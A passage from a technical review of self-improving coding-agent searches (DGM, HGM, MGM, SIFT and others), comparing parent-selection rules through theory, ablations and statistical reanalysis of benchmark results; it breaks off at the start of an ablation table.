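One test problem is set cover, which asks for the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that contains all m items. MAP-Elites finds a collection with at most ln m + 1 times the minimum weight in expected polynomial time, which means the expected time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. On some instances, the other search needs exponential time even to get below 2^(m+1)/m times the minimum. For 20 items, those factors are about 4 and 105,000.

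This is the strongest theoretical support for archives, because the two searches differ only in which solutions compete. But the exponential gap concerns specially constructed instances, and polynomial time may still mean far more than 80 rounds. Unlike the archive in that result, the DGM's has no cells and keeps every working agent, so nothing in its design ensures that the weak agents it builds on differ from one another in useful ways.

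### Global metaproductivity and CMP

Theory also offers a standard for judging lineage-based selection. Wang and colleagues define two measures of how valuable it is to modify a given agent. The broader one is global metaproductivity (GMP). For a tree T and an agent a,

GMP(T, a) = E[U(final agent)],

where the search modifies a next and then continues under its usual rules until the budget runs out. As before, U is the share of tasks an agent solves. GMP is what reinforcement learning calls an action value, or Q-value: the expected final outcome of taking one action now and following a given policy afterwards. A search that knew the GMP of every agent under the best possible policy could always make the best choice.

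Clade-metaproductivity (CMP) considers only the agent and its descendants:

CMP(T, a) = E[U(best agent in a's clade at the end)].

"Best" here means the agent that the search's final scoring would rank highest. If that scoring is accurate, CMP is the expected maximum score in the clade. Both measures depend on how the rest of the search is run, so the same agent may have different CMPs under best-only selection and the HGM.

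The two measures can differ a great deal. If the final agent comes from a different branch of the tree, its score counts towards a's GMP but not towards a's CMP.

### Theorem 1, step by step

Wang and colleagues prove that access to the true CMP is enough to implement a Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program that accepts only changes it can prove useful. The result, their Theorem 1, holds in a simplified setting:

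- Only the final agent's performance counts.
- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test takes place or on earlier tests.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of budget.

The full proof Wang and colleagues give in an appendix also assumes that the budget is finite and known and that the machine knows the utility function. They therefore leave out evaluations altogether. The argument then runs as follows:

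1. The machine has one parent, the parent's newest child and b units of budget. It can accept the child, which then becomes the parent, or reject it and keep the old parent.
2. The chosen agent produces a new child, and the budget falls to b − 1.
3. When the budget reaches zero, the machine returns either the last parent or the last child.
4. The machine never goes back to an ancestor it has left behind. Whatever it finally returns must therefore belong to the clade of the agent it chooses now.
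5. The final scoring gives 1 to the returned agent and 0 to all others, so the "best" agent in the chosen clade is the one the machine returns. The CMP of the chosen agent is therefore the expected utility of the final agent, which is the action value of the choice.
6. The machine compares the two CMPs and takes the higher, keeping the parent in a tie. If it chooses this way at every step, its policy is optimal by the Bellman equation, a standard result about decisions made in sequence.

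The fourth step makes CMP equal to the action value, but that step fails once a search keeps an archive. Suppose the search has one modification left, the parent scores 60% and its child scores 50%. Modifying the parent again would produce nothing better than 60%. Modifying the child has a 10% chance of producing an agent that scores 90%, and otherwise produces nothing above 50%.

The parent's CMP is 60%, and the child's is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 90 = 54%. A Gödel machine should reject the child, because accepting it means giving up the parent. A search with an archive can modify the child and still return the parent if the modification fails. Its expected result is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 90 = 63%, so it should modify the child, even though the child has the lower CMP. GMP leads to the right choice here because it includes the parent as a fallback.

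In a tree, the true CMP is also biased towards ancestors. A parent's clade contains its child's clade, so however the search proceeds, the best agent in the parent's clade is at least as good as the best in the child's. When many rounds remain and one modification hardly affects the outcome, a search that always picked the agent with the highest true CMP would tend to modify the original agent repeatedly. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't establish that CMP is the right guide for the kind of tree search HGM performs.

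### From CMP to the HGM's estimate

The HGM estimates CMP using the clade's pooled pass rate. This rate is an average of past results, whereas CMP is an expected future maximum. The average avoids the bias towards ancestors because poor results elsewhere in a parent's clade can pull the parent's rate below its child's.

The average can also hide a clade's best agent. Suppose one clade has an agent that passes 70% of its tasks and four that pass 20%, while another has five agents that all pass 45%. If every agent gets 20 evaluations, the pooled rates are 30% and 45%, so the clade with the better top agent ranks lower. The HGM tests strong agents more often, which can correct this. If the 70% agent gets 60 evaluations and the four weak ones get 10 each, that clade's rate rises to 50%. The ranking therefore depends on both how good the agents are and how the search has distributed its tests.

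Every new agent, including a stepping stone, starts with only its own pass rate. In the A and B example, the agent with A looks like a 45% agent until one of its children has B. Children that lack B don't raise its clade's rate. Once a child has both changes, it scores 70% and leads the archive, so best-only selection would build on it too.

The HGM may still reach A early, but because its draws are random, not because the lineage provides any information. Suppose the tree holds only the leader, which passed 30 of 60 evaluations, and its child with A, which passed 27 of 60. The child would get the higher draw about 38% of the time at the start of the search, but only about 19% of the time with the same results and an eighth of the budget left.

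Pooling is more useful when a lineage improves gradually, or when a strong agent keeps producing poor children. How well descendants' results predict later success is an empirical question. It depends on whether agents pass on the ability to produce good children.

### A simulation on an additive landscape

Liu and colleagues compared DGM-style and HGM-style searches in a simulation, alongside their own Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), which bases edits on evidence from several tasks or from another lineage. Each simulated agent is a string of 100 bits, and each bit stands for a feature of the scaffold that is either right or wrong. A task checks five of the bits, and the agent passes only if all five are right. An agent with d wrong bits therefore passes a task with probability

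((100 − d) / 100)^5.

The simulated agents start with 10, 20, 40 or 80 wrong bits, which gives pass rates of about 59%, 33%, 8% and 0.03%. In the DGM-style and HGM-style searches, an edit has a 25% chance of fixing a wrong bit and a 5% chance of breaking a correct one. Each search has 500 units, and each evaluation or edit uses one. Liu and colleagues ran every setting with 100 random seeds and counted the wrong bits in the best agent.

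The DGM-style search keeps a population of five agents and gives each one 10 evaluations per generation, regardless of how well it performs. These evaluations use 50 units per generation, so the budget covers fewer than ten generations once edits are included. The HGM-style search gives more evaluations to promising agents and can edit an agent after as few as three. MGM came closest to the ideal agent whenever its extra evidence made its edits more accurate, and otherwise performed much like the HGM-style search.

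The simulation mainly compares ways of dividing a budget between tests and edits. Fixing a wrong bit never makes an agent fail a task it would otherwise pass, though some fixes leave the score unchanged because the task also depends on another wrong bit. Since no useful change requires a temporary loss, the simulation can't test the value of stepping stones, which are lower-scoring agents that lead to better ones.

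The model also can't test the main idea behind CMP, because every agent within a search follows the same rules for fixing and breaking bits. No agent therefore has a hidden ability to produce good children that its descendants could reveal. The DGM-style search is also only a loose imitation of the real DGM, whose archive isn't limited to five agents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't capture the full complexity of real scaffolds.

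### How many agents to create

Research on bandit problems, which underlie the HGM's rule for creating agents, addresses how to divide a budget between trying new options and retesting old ones. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) studies a gambler who has an unlimited supply of slot machines and is judged only on the one chosen at the end, which matches the aim of finding one good final agent. Trying more machines makes it more likely that a very good one is among them, but leaves fewer plays to identify it.

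The best balance depends on how rare good machines are. Carpentier and Valko assume that the chance of drawing a machine within ε of the best possible one is roughly proportional to ε^β. A larger β means that near-best machines are rarer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap between the chosen machine and the best possible one shrinks with the number of plays n as

n^(−1/2) if β is below 2, and n^(−1/β) if β is above 2.

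Halving the gap takes four times the budget when good machines are fairly common, but 16 times when they are rarer (β = 4). *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2023) later added a lower bound on the chance of ending with a poor machine under a fixed budget.

For β below 2, Carpentier and Valko's algorithm tries a number of machines proportional to n^(β/2). The HGM's exponent of 0.6 would match this rule at β = 1.2, but nobody has established β for coding agents. Carpentier and Valko also found that a gambler judged on the final choice should try more machines than one maximising total winnings. The HGM's rule comes from work on total winnings, so it may create too few agents for the HGM's purpose, although the designers were free to set the exponent higher.

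These bandit models treat every new machine as an independent draw, whereas a new agent inherits most of its code from its parent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such models leave out the tree structure. If new agents were independent draws, the choice of parent would make no difference, and best-only selection, archive sampling and lineage-based selection would do equally well with the same schedule of tests.

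## Experiments that remove one part of a system

An ablation of a search rule changes how the search picks parents and keeps everything else the same, including the model, the starting agent, the tasks and the number of rounds. The DGM provides the most direct comparison of best-only selection with archive sampling. Experiments on later systems add repeated runs and newer models, but none includes a pure best-only search.

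### Four versions of the DGM

Zhang and colleagues compared the full DGM with three reduced versions on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, in runs of 80 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents in both experiments. During tests, the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench and o3-mini for Polyglot. The scores come from the same subsets of tasks that guided the search, up to 200 tasks on SWE-bench and 50 on Polyglot.

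Two of the reduced versions change how the search picks a parent. One always picks the latest agent, and the other always picks the best one to imitate SICA. The third keeps archive sampling but has the starting agent do all the editing, so a better agent can't use its new tools to produce better children.

| Version | Parent | Editor | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
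| Full DGM | Drawn from the archive | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best-only | Highest scorer | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | Drawn from the archive | The starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest-only | Newest working agent | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The latest-only search gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. In their main text, Zhang and colleagues compare the full DGM with this version and the fixed-editor version, and conclude that an archive is essential for sustained progress. They report the best-only results in an appendix.

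Latest-only selection is a much weaker baseline than best-only selection because it can't return to a better agent after a bad edit. On SWE-bench, best-only selection beat latest-only selection by 16.7 points, and the full DGM beat best-only selection by 10.3. On Polyglot, the gaps were 16 and 8 points. Best-only selection achieved about two thirds of the full DGM's lead over latest-only selection without choosing weaker parents, so only the remaining third is evidence that weaker agents serve as stepping stones to better ones.

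In these runs, the version with an archive and a fixed editor did about as well as the version with self-improving editors and best-only selection.

The full DGM also produced more working agents than the latest-only and fixed-editor versions. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of its children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% for each of the other two, or about 41 agents against 26 over 80 rounds. It therefore had more agents to choose from, and its SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as either of the others. Zhang and colleagues report neither the share of working agents nor the cost for best-only selection, so its comparison with archive sampling used the same number of rounds but perhaps not the same amount of compute.

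### Whether chance could explain the best-only gap

The 8-point gap on Polyglot is four tasks out of 50, with the full DGM's best agent solving 19 and the best-only agent solving 15. In the case most favourable to the archive, the DGM's agent solved the same 15 tasks plus four more, so the agents' results differ on only four tasks. Even then, if the two agents were equally good, all four differences would favour the same agent with probability 2 × (1/2)^4, or 0.125. The results on these 50 tasks therefore can't establish that one agent is better than the other.

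The three repeated runs of the full DGM on Polyglot are more informative. Their mean score is 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If each score is a whole number of tasks out of 50, the three scores must be 38%, 42% and 42%, so the main run was probably the lowest of the three. The best-only score of 30.0% is more than four standard deviations below the mean. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and a t-test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.06. This is suggestive evidence that best-only search does worse, provided best-only searches vary as little as archive searches do. Zhang and colleagues report only one best-only score per benchmark, so that assumption can't be checked.

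The gap on SWE-bench is harder to judge because the two scores may come from different numbers of tasks. Only agents that score above 40% on the first 60 tasks are tested on all 200. The best-only score of 39.7% doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 60 or 200, but it fits both 23 of 58 and 79 of 199, so at least one task probably gave no result. If the full DGM's 50.0% is 100 of 200 tasks, the standard error of the 10.3-point gap is about 7 points with 58 best-only tasks and 5 points with 199. Results for each task could reduce this error.

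That calculation leaves out chance variation in the search itself. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, estimated it from the DGM's public logs. The logs hold one run each of the full, fixed-editor and latest-only versions on each benchmark, but no best-only run. The latest-only log for Polyglot covers only 20 attempts.

The three SWE-bench searches were simulated many times. In the simulations, the edits had no effect on average, but some helped and others did harm, by about as much as in the real run. The table shows the best score each search reached.

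| Version | Real run | Median simulated run | Middle 90% of simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed editor | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| Latest-only | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The best-only score of 39.7% falls near the bottom of the range for the full DGM, so a single unlucky archive run could have scored that low. The ranges are rough because the simulation's settings come from the same runs it simulates. The latest-only range is narrow partly because He treats the small score changes in that run as measurement noise.

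If full DGM runs vary this much, their standard deviation on SWE-bench is about 8.5 points. If best-only runs vary equally, an experiment would need roughly a dozen runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The existing comparison used one run of each. Archive sampling scored higher on both benchmarks, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be with only one benchmark, but the size of the advantage remains very uncertain.

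### Scores outside the search tasks

The DGM's best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search and 30.7% (69 of 225) on the full benchmark, which includes those 50. If it solved the same 19 search tasks in both evaluations, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. The same calculation gives 14.3% for the starting agent. The improvement was therefore about 14 points on the 175 other tasks, compared with 24 on the search tasks.

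Zhang and colleagues ran only these two agents on the full benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the archive's lead over best-only selection would remain there. If the best-only agent still scored 30.0%, it would nearly match the full DGM's agent. If its score fell by the same proportion, it would score about 24%.

The Polyglot improvement also depended heavily on the model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced o3-mini, the improved agent scored 33.3% on the full benchmark and the starting agent 32.0%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run transferred better. It scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its search, close to the score of the agent developed on Polyglot. On 200 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. Some of what the DGM found is therefore useful beyond the search tasks, but these results can't be credited to archive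 sampling without the same tests on the reduced versions.

### Repeated runs in Hyperagents

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran every version of their *Hyperagents* system five times and tested the final agents on separate tasks. The system extends the DGM by letting an agent also rewrite the procedure it uses to propose changes. It draws parents from an archive with almost the same formula as the DGM. The main difference is that the sigmoid's midpoint is the average of the three best scores instead of a fixed 50%.

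Each run lasted 100 rounds and covered two kinds of work. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns to move. During the search, the reward functions had to teach the robot to walk forward. In the final test, the agents had to write new reward functions that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test score of the five runs, with a 95% interval in parentheses.

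| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Archive sampling | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Latest-only | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Archive with a fixed editor | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

The intervals are wide, but every archive run beat every latest-only run in both domains. This follows from how Zhang, Zhao and colleagues calculated the intervals. They used bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing five results at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, and taking the median each time. The highest result is the median in about 5.8% of draws, and so is the lowest. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, so it extends from the worst run to the best. The worst archive run on paper review therefore scored 0.590, and the best latest-only run scored 0.560. In robot reward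 design, the corresponding scores were 0.355 and 0.348.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that these differences are significant at p < 0.05 using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares results in pairs. With five pairs, the smallest possible exact p-value is 1/32 (0.031) for a one-sided test and 0.0625 for a two-sided test. The reported result therefore requires either a one-sided test or an approximation that is unreliable for so few pairs.

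The signed-rank test is also a poor fit because separate runs have no natural pairing. A rank-sum test, which needs no pairing, gives a two-sided p-value of 2/252, or about 0.008, when all five results in one group exceed all five in the other. The evidence here that archive sampling beats latest-only selection is therefore stronger than the signed-rank test suggests.

The size of the paper-review gap is misleading, though. The starting agent scores zero because it doesn't give its answers in the required format, however well it judges the papers. The latest-only median of zero means that at least three of the five runs ended with an agent that still scored zero, probably for the same reason. An agent that accepts nearly every paper scores about 0.5, so the archive's median of 0.710 is only about 0.2 higher.

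Best-only selection would probably have avoided much of this failure. A change that fixes the output format raises the score immediately, so a best-only search would keep building on it, whereas a latest-only search can lose the fix in a later edit. *Hyperagents* doesn't include a best-only version, so its results don't show whether building on weaker agents helps.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the same system five times on Polyglot, with the DGM's models and 80 rounds, which gives another estimate of how much archive searches vary. Scores on the 50 search tasks ranged from 30% to 38%, with a median of 34%. This range is as wide as the gap between the full DGM and its best-only version, and includes both their scores. The comparison is indirect because the two systems propose changes differently, but it is another reason not to rely on a single best-only run.

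### Letting agents write the selection rule

In a further experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the agents change how the search picked parents. The search first drew parents uniformly at random from the archive. The newest agent's code then chose the next parents, and agents could edit that code. Two other versions used fixed rules. One chose parents uniformly at random, and the other used the usual handcrafted formula. Each version had five runs, and the scores below are averages over paper review and robot reward design.

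| Rule for choosing parents | Median test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random choice | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Rule that agents could edit | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handcrafted formula | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of the upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard method for bandit problems. It adds a bonus to each agent's score:

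UCB score = normalised score + c × √( log(total children + 1) / (children + 1) ),

where c sets how strongly the search favours agents with few children. Some later rules also rewarded diversity or explored more widely when scores stopped rising. None of the differences between the three versions was statistically significant, and the worst run with the handcrafted formula scored below the worst run with random choice. The agents reinvented well-known methods but did not find a rule that clearly improved on the handcrafted one.

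Uniform random choice and latest-only selection both ignore scores when picking a parent, but random choice reached 0.428, while the two medians for latest-only selection average 0.058. Lack of access to earlier agents helps explain why latest-only selection did so badly. Among rules that draw from an archive, the choice of formula made a smaller difference, which five runs were too few to measure reliably.

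### Linear and archive search with newer models

Latest-only selection looks much less hopeless with more recent models. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) compared linear search (latest-only selection) with archive search. Both searches started with an agent adapted from the DGM's and made ten revisions. In one setting, GPT-5.6 Sol edited the agents and GPT-5.6 Luna ran them on the test tasks. In the other, DeepSeek V4 Pro edited the agents and DeepSeek V4 Flash ran them.

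After the first revision, the archive search alternates between drawing a parent uniformly at random from the archive and choosing the highest-scoring agent. Half of its ten revisions therefore start from a random parent, and most of the others start from the highest-scoring agent. Both searches score each new agent on ten SWE-bench tasks and return the revision with the highest score.

Yang and colleagues then tested the chosen agents on 110 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. The last column below shows the percentages converted to task counts and summed over both settings, for a maximum of 340.

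| Search | GPT, Verified | GPT, Multilingual | DeepSeek, Verified | DeepSeek, Multilingual | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 76.4% | 53.3% | 81.8% | 68.3% | 247 |
| Linear | 77.3% | 60.0% | 81.8% | 73.3% | 255 |
| Archive | 76.4% | 56.7% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 255 |

Linear search did better in three of the four comparisons, and archive search did better in the fourth by a wider margin. The two methods solved the same number of tasks in total. Archive search cost less, at $7.53 against $12.35 with the GPT models and $7.90 against $8.59 with DeepSeek, but each search ran only once per setting.

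Yang and colleagues' method, SelfSearch, also builds on the newest agent every time. It runs two chains side by side. Each agent reads records of how the previous agents modified themselves, and the search uses no benchmark scores. The final agents of the two chains each solved 258 of the 340 tasks, three more than the agents from the linear and archive searches.

It isn't certain why latest-only selection did so much worse in the DGM, but one likely reason is that newer models make fewer harmful edits. If nearly every child works and few are much worse than their parents, a search has less need to return to an earlier agent.

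However, this experiment was not a good test of stepping stones. Only five revisions started from a randomly drawn parent, so a weak agent had little time to produce a strong descendant. The starting agents already solved about 80% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which left limited room to improve. The ten tasks that guided the search all came from Django, and the standard error of a ten-task score is about 13 points at a pass rate of 80%, so neither search had much reliable information about which agent was best.

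### Other tests of parent choice

No later ablation appears to have repeated the DGM's comparison of best-only selection with archive sampling, though some experiments address related choices. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that creates seven children from one parent and combines their useful changes into a single agent. Its ablations, mostly single runs, replace the combining step with several ways of selecting one of the seven. They don't test whether to return to an older or weaker parent.

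Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, came closer to testing which parent to modify. They applied the same modification process to different agents in each of four existing pools and measured how much the children improved. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any pool. They also compared sixteen evolved agents with their starting agents over repeated tests, and found that every one had gained some tasks and lost others. In one case, average success rose by 5.2 points even though the evolved agent no longer solved ten tasks that its starting agent had sometimes solved. A lower-scoring agent may therefore have useful abilities that the highest-scoring one lacks.

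Four pools are too few to show that a high score is a bad guide to choosing a parent. If each pool held five agents and score were unrelated to improvement, there would still be about a 41% chance that the top scorer didn't improve the most in any of the four. A search also doesn't need to maximise average improvement, because a strong agent can improve less and still have better children. For example, a parent scoring 60% whose children gain 2 points produces better agents than a parent scoring 50% whose children gain 8.

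## Comparisons between complete systems

None of these ablations includes lineage-based selection. The evidence for it comes from comparisons between complete systems, which differ in more than how they choose a parent. The HGM beat the DGM and SICA by a few tasks. Later systems that gave the editing agent more to read beat the HGM or the DGM, sometimes by a much larger margin.

### The HGM against the DGM and SICA

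Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent, adapted from the DGM's, and 800 evaluations each. For SWE-Verified-60, GPT-5 edited the agents and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. For Polyglot, a large Qwen3-Coder model edited the agents and a small one attempted the tasks. The table shows the final agents' scores and the task counts they imply.

| System | SWE-Verified-60 | Tasks | Polyglot | Tasks |
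|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 24 of 60 | 20.3% | 12 of 59 |
| SICA (best-only) | 50.0% | 30 of 60 | 25.4% | 15 of 59 |
| DGM (archive sampling) | 53.3% | 32 of 60 | 27.1% | 16 of 59 |
| HGM (lineage-based) | 56.7% | 34 of 60 | 30.5% | 18 of 59 |

The Polyglot percentages all fit 59 tasks, so one task in a set of 60 probably gave no result.

The HGM's agent solved two more tasks than the DGM's agent on each benchmark. In the case most favourable to the HGM, its agent solved every task that the DGM's agent solved, plus two more. But if two equally good agents differed on only two tasks, the same agent would solve both of them half the time. The HGM came first on both benchmarks, but this would happen one time in nine if the three systems were equally good.

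Each system ran once per benchmark, so chance in the search also affected the scores. The simulations based on the DGM's logs suggested a standard deviation of about 8.5 points between runs on SWE-bench. If these searches varied as much, an experiment would need roughly 100 runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.3-point difference.

SICA's score on SWE-Verified-60 comes from an incomplete run. After 360 evaluations, 45% of the budget, its requests repeatedly became too long for the language model. Since SICA tests every agent on all the tasks, it had probably tested only six agents by then, including the starting one. Best-only selection had therefore raised the score by six tasks with about five self-modifications. The requests probably became too long because SICA lets the parent read the whole search history, which best-only search doesn't require.

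### What else differed

The HGM chooses parents differently from SICA and the DGM, and it spreads its tests over many more agents. With 800 evaluations it can create about 56 agents, while the other two can fully test only about 13. It also picks its final agent by a cautious estimate of the pass rate, whereas SICA and the DGM return the agent with the highest measured pass rate.

The number of agents may matter most. The DGM can create more than 13 if some fail the ten-task stage, but it has far fewer chances than the HGM to find a good modification. If agents' true pass rates had a standard deviation of 5 points and each new agent were an independent draw, the best of 56 agents would be about 3 points better on average than the best of 13. That is about the size of the HGM's lead over the DGM, although the HGM would have less evidence about which agent was best.

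The budget was also small for the DGM, whose original experiments ran for 80 rounds. A search that fully tests only about 13 agents leaves little time for a weak agent in the archive to produce a strong descendant.

The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of lineage-based selection from the effects of the HGM's other changes. An ablation could do so by keeping the HGM's testing and scheduling rules but drawing parents according to their own passes and failures instead of their clades'. The two versions would treat agents without children identically, so any difference in results would come from how they treat agents with children. The ICLR 2026 version of Wang and colleagues' study does not include this experiment.

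### The HGM's longer run and transfer tests

Wang and colleagues also ran the HGM for 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, enough to create about 220 agents under its rule for adding them. They removed the starting agent's file-editing tool, leaving only the shell, and raised the time limit for each edit or task from one hour to five. With GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2% (266 tasks) to 61.4% (307 tasks).

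This gain is much harder to attribute to chance than the two-task leads. Even if the two scores came from separate sets of 500 tasks, the gap would be about 2.6 standard errors. But the search used these same tasks to choose its agents, and neither the DGM nor SICA was run for this long. The result shows that the HGM can keep improving an agent with a larger budget, but not that another rule would have done worse.

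Tests on SWE-bench Lite better indicate how much of the gain carries over to new tasks. The benchmark has 300 tasks, 93 of which also appear in SWE-bench Verified. The table separates the 207 new tasks from the full set and includes SWE-agent, a coding agent designed by people.

| Agent and model | 207 new tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HGM's starting agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| HGM's final agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
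| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| HGM's final agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |

On the new tasks, the final agent solved 83 and the starting agent 72, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. On the 93 overlapping tasks, the final agent solved four more, a gain of 4.3 points. The improvement therefore extended to tasks outside the search. With GPT-5 mini, HGM's agent solved one more new task than SWE-agent, so it matched the human design but did not clearly beat it. The last two rows are less informative because the agents use different models.

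### A later comparison on Polyglot

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* compares a newer system, SIFT, with the HGM, DGM and SICA. SIFT has a language model judge agents by reading their code before any tests finish. The judge compares each new agent with up to ten strong ones, and SIFT combines the results into a ranking. It then draws parents with probability proportional to

exp(−α × judge rank − β × accuracy rank − η × log(1 + times chosen)),

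where rank 1 is the best and α, β and η set the influence of each term. SIFT can modify an agent that it hasn't finished testing, using the parent's accuracy in the meantime.

With the small Qwen3-Coder model, SIFT scored 31.1% with one judge and 32.0% with another, while the SIFT paper lists 30.5% for the HGM. But SIFT's scores cover all 225 Polyglot tasks, while the HGM's published score is consistent with a test on 59 tasks. On 59 tasks, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 6 points, so this comparison can't establish which system is better.

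SIFT's tests without a judge are more useful because they change the information used to choose parents within one system. With o3-mini running the agents, SIFT scored 35.1% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 31.6% with GPT-5 mini and 29.8% with no judge. Three further judged runs with o3-mini scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. Every judged run scored higher than the unjudged run, but one unjudged run is too few to estimate the benefit. The judge also affects which agents SIFT tests first, so these tests don't isolate the effect of parent choice.

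*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* shows that scores on the tasks used in a search can be misleading. Its experiment used TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 search tasks, and the highest scorers from the searches with and without a judge each solved 19. In three runs on all 89 tasks, these two agents averaged 28.1% and 29.2%, respectively, compared with 29.2% for the starting agent.

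The apparent five-task gains had disappeared. One of the two agents had a new step for checking its own work, but its code left that step off by default. The agent the judge ranked first had solved only 18 of the search tasks, yet averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark. The HGM's two-task leads over the DGM were also measured on the tasks that guided the searches, and Wang and colleagues did not compare the three systems' agents on new tasks.

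### Mendel Gödel Machine: changing the evidence for each edit

A search can also improve by making better edits to whichever parent it chooses. The DGM and HGM usually show the editing agent one failed attempt at one task. The failure might reveal a general weakness in the scaffold or just an accident on that task. MGM, the system that Liu and colleagues built on the HGM, keeps the HGM's rules for allocating tests and selecting promising clades but uses three kinds of edit:

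- Clonal mutation uses the record of one failed attempt, as before.
- Reaction-norm mutation compares the same agent's attempts at two tasks, at least one of which it failed, and looks for a recurring weakness.
- Cross-lineage hybridization compares attempts at the same task by agents from different branches.

When all three are possible, MGM chooses clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the other two 45%. The comparisons reuse existing records, so they need no extra evaluations. In hybridization, MGM prompts an agent to work out what another agent did differently and adapt that behaviour to its own scaffold, rather than copying code from one to the other.

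In one example, an agent learned to read a task's tests closely and follow the exact function names and error messages they required. Its descendant kept this habit and solved a JavaScript task that an agent in another branch had failed. Hybridization gave the failing branch access to the successful attempt, and the resulting child solved the task too.

Hybridization also partly changes how parents are chosen. HGM's rule first selects an agent, and MGM then finds another that attempted the same task. If only one of them solved it, MGM edits the one that failed, even if HGM's rule selected the other. If both failed, MGM edits the stronger one.

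#### Results against the HGM

Liu and colleagues ran HGM and MGM with the same starting agent and model, and allowed each 200 evaluations and 24 self-modifications. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B except where the table lists another. The agents in the transfer rows come from the first two searches and were not modified further.

| Test | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on SWE-Verified-60 | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
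| Search on Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Search on SWE-Verified-60 with Qwen3-Coder-Next | 33.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench agents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

MGM leads in every row, but the rows come from only three pairs of searches, in which it led by three tasks, nine tasks and one task. Only the nine-task lead on Polyglot (55 of 59 against 46) is too large to dismiss easily as luck in the choice of tasks. MGM's agent solved 210 of the full benchmark's 225 tasks, so its score did not drop on tasks outside the search set.

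The Polyglot agent's last major change may explain much of its high score. The change makes the agent run the task's test suite, read the output and repair its solution up to five times. Liu and colleagues say that agents had no access to private tests or their results during the search, so it is unclear how the tests the agent runs relate to those that grade it. A search that finds this procedure could gain many points at once, and another run of the HGM might find it too.

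HGM's score also depended on a final agent selected on little evidence. That agent had a pass rate of 0.71 after 14 evaluations, while MGM's had 0.91 after 35. Another HGM agent had passed all five of its tests and would have ranked higher under the first-percentile rule that Wang and colleagues described, with a cautious estimate of 0.46 against the selected agent's 0.40. Liu and colleagues apparently used a different setting, and the search may have produced a better agent than the one it returned.

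On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger codebases, HGM's agent solved 13.3% of 60 tasks, compared with 16.7% for its starting agent. That is a difference of two tasks, which isn't good evidence that the changes did harm. Across SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, the starting agent solved 35 of 120 tasks, HGM's agent 34 and MGM's agent 49. HGM's large gain on Polyglot therefore did not carry over to these benchmarks, but part of MGM's did.

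The agents from the SWE-bench searches transferred better to new models. HGM's agent beat the starting agent by 25 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 5 points with the model used in the search. These tests used the same 60 tasks, so they don't show whether the agents' gains transfer to new problems.

#### What the ablations leave open

Liu and colleagues repeated the Polyglot search without each of the new kinds of edit:

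| System | Kinds of edit | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
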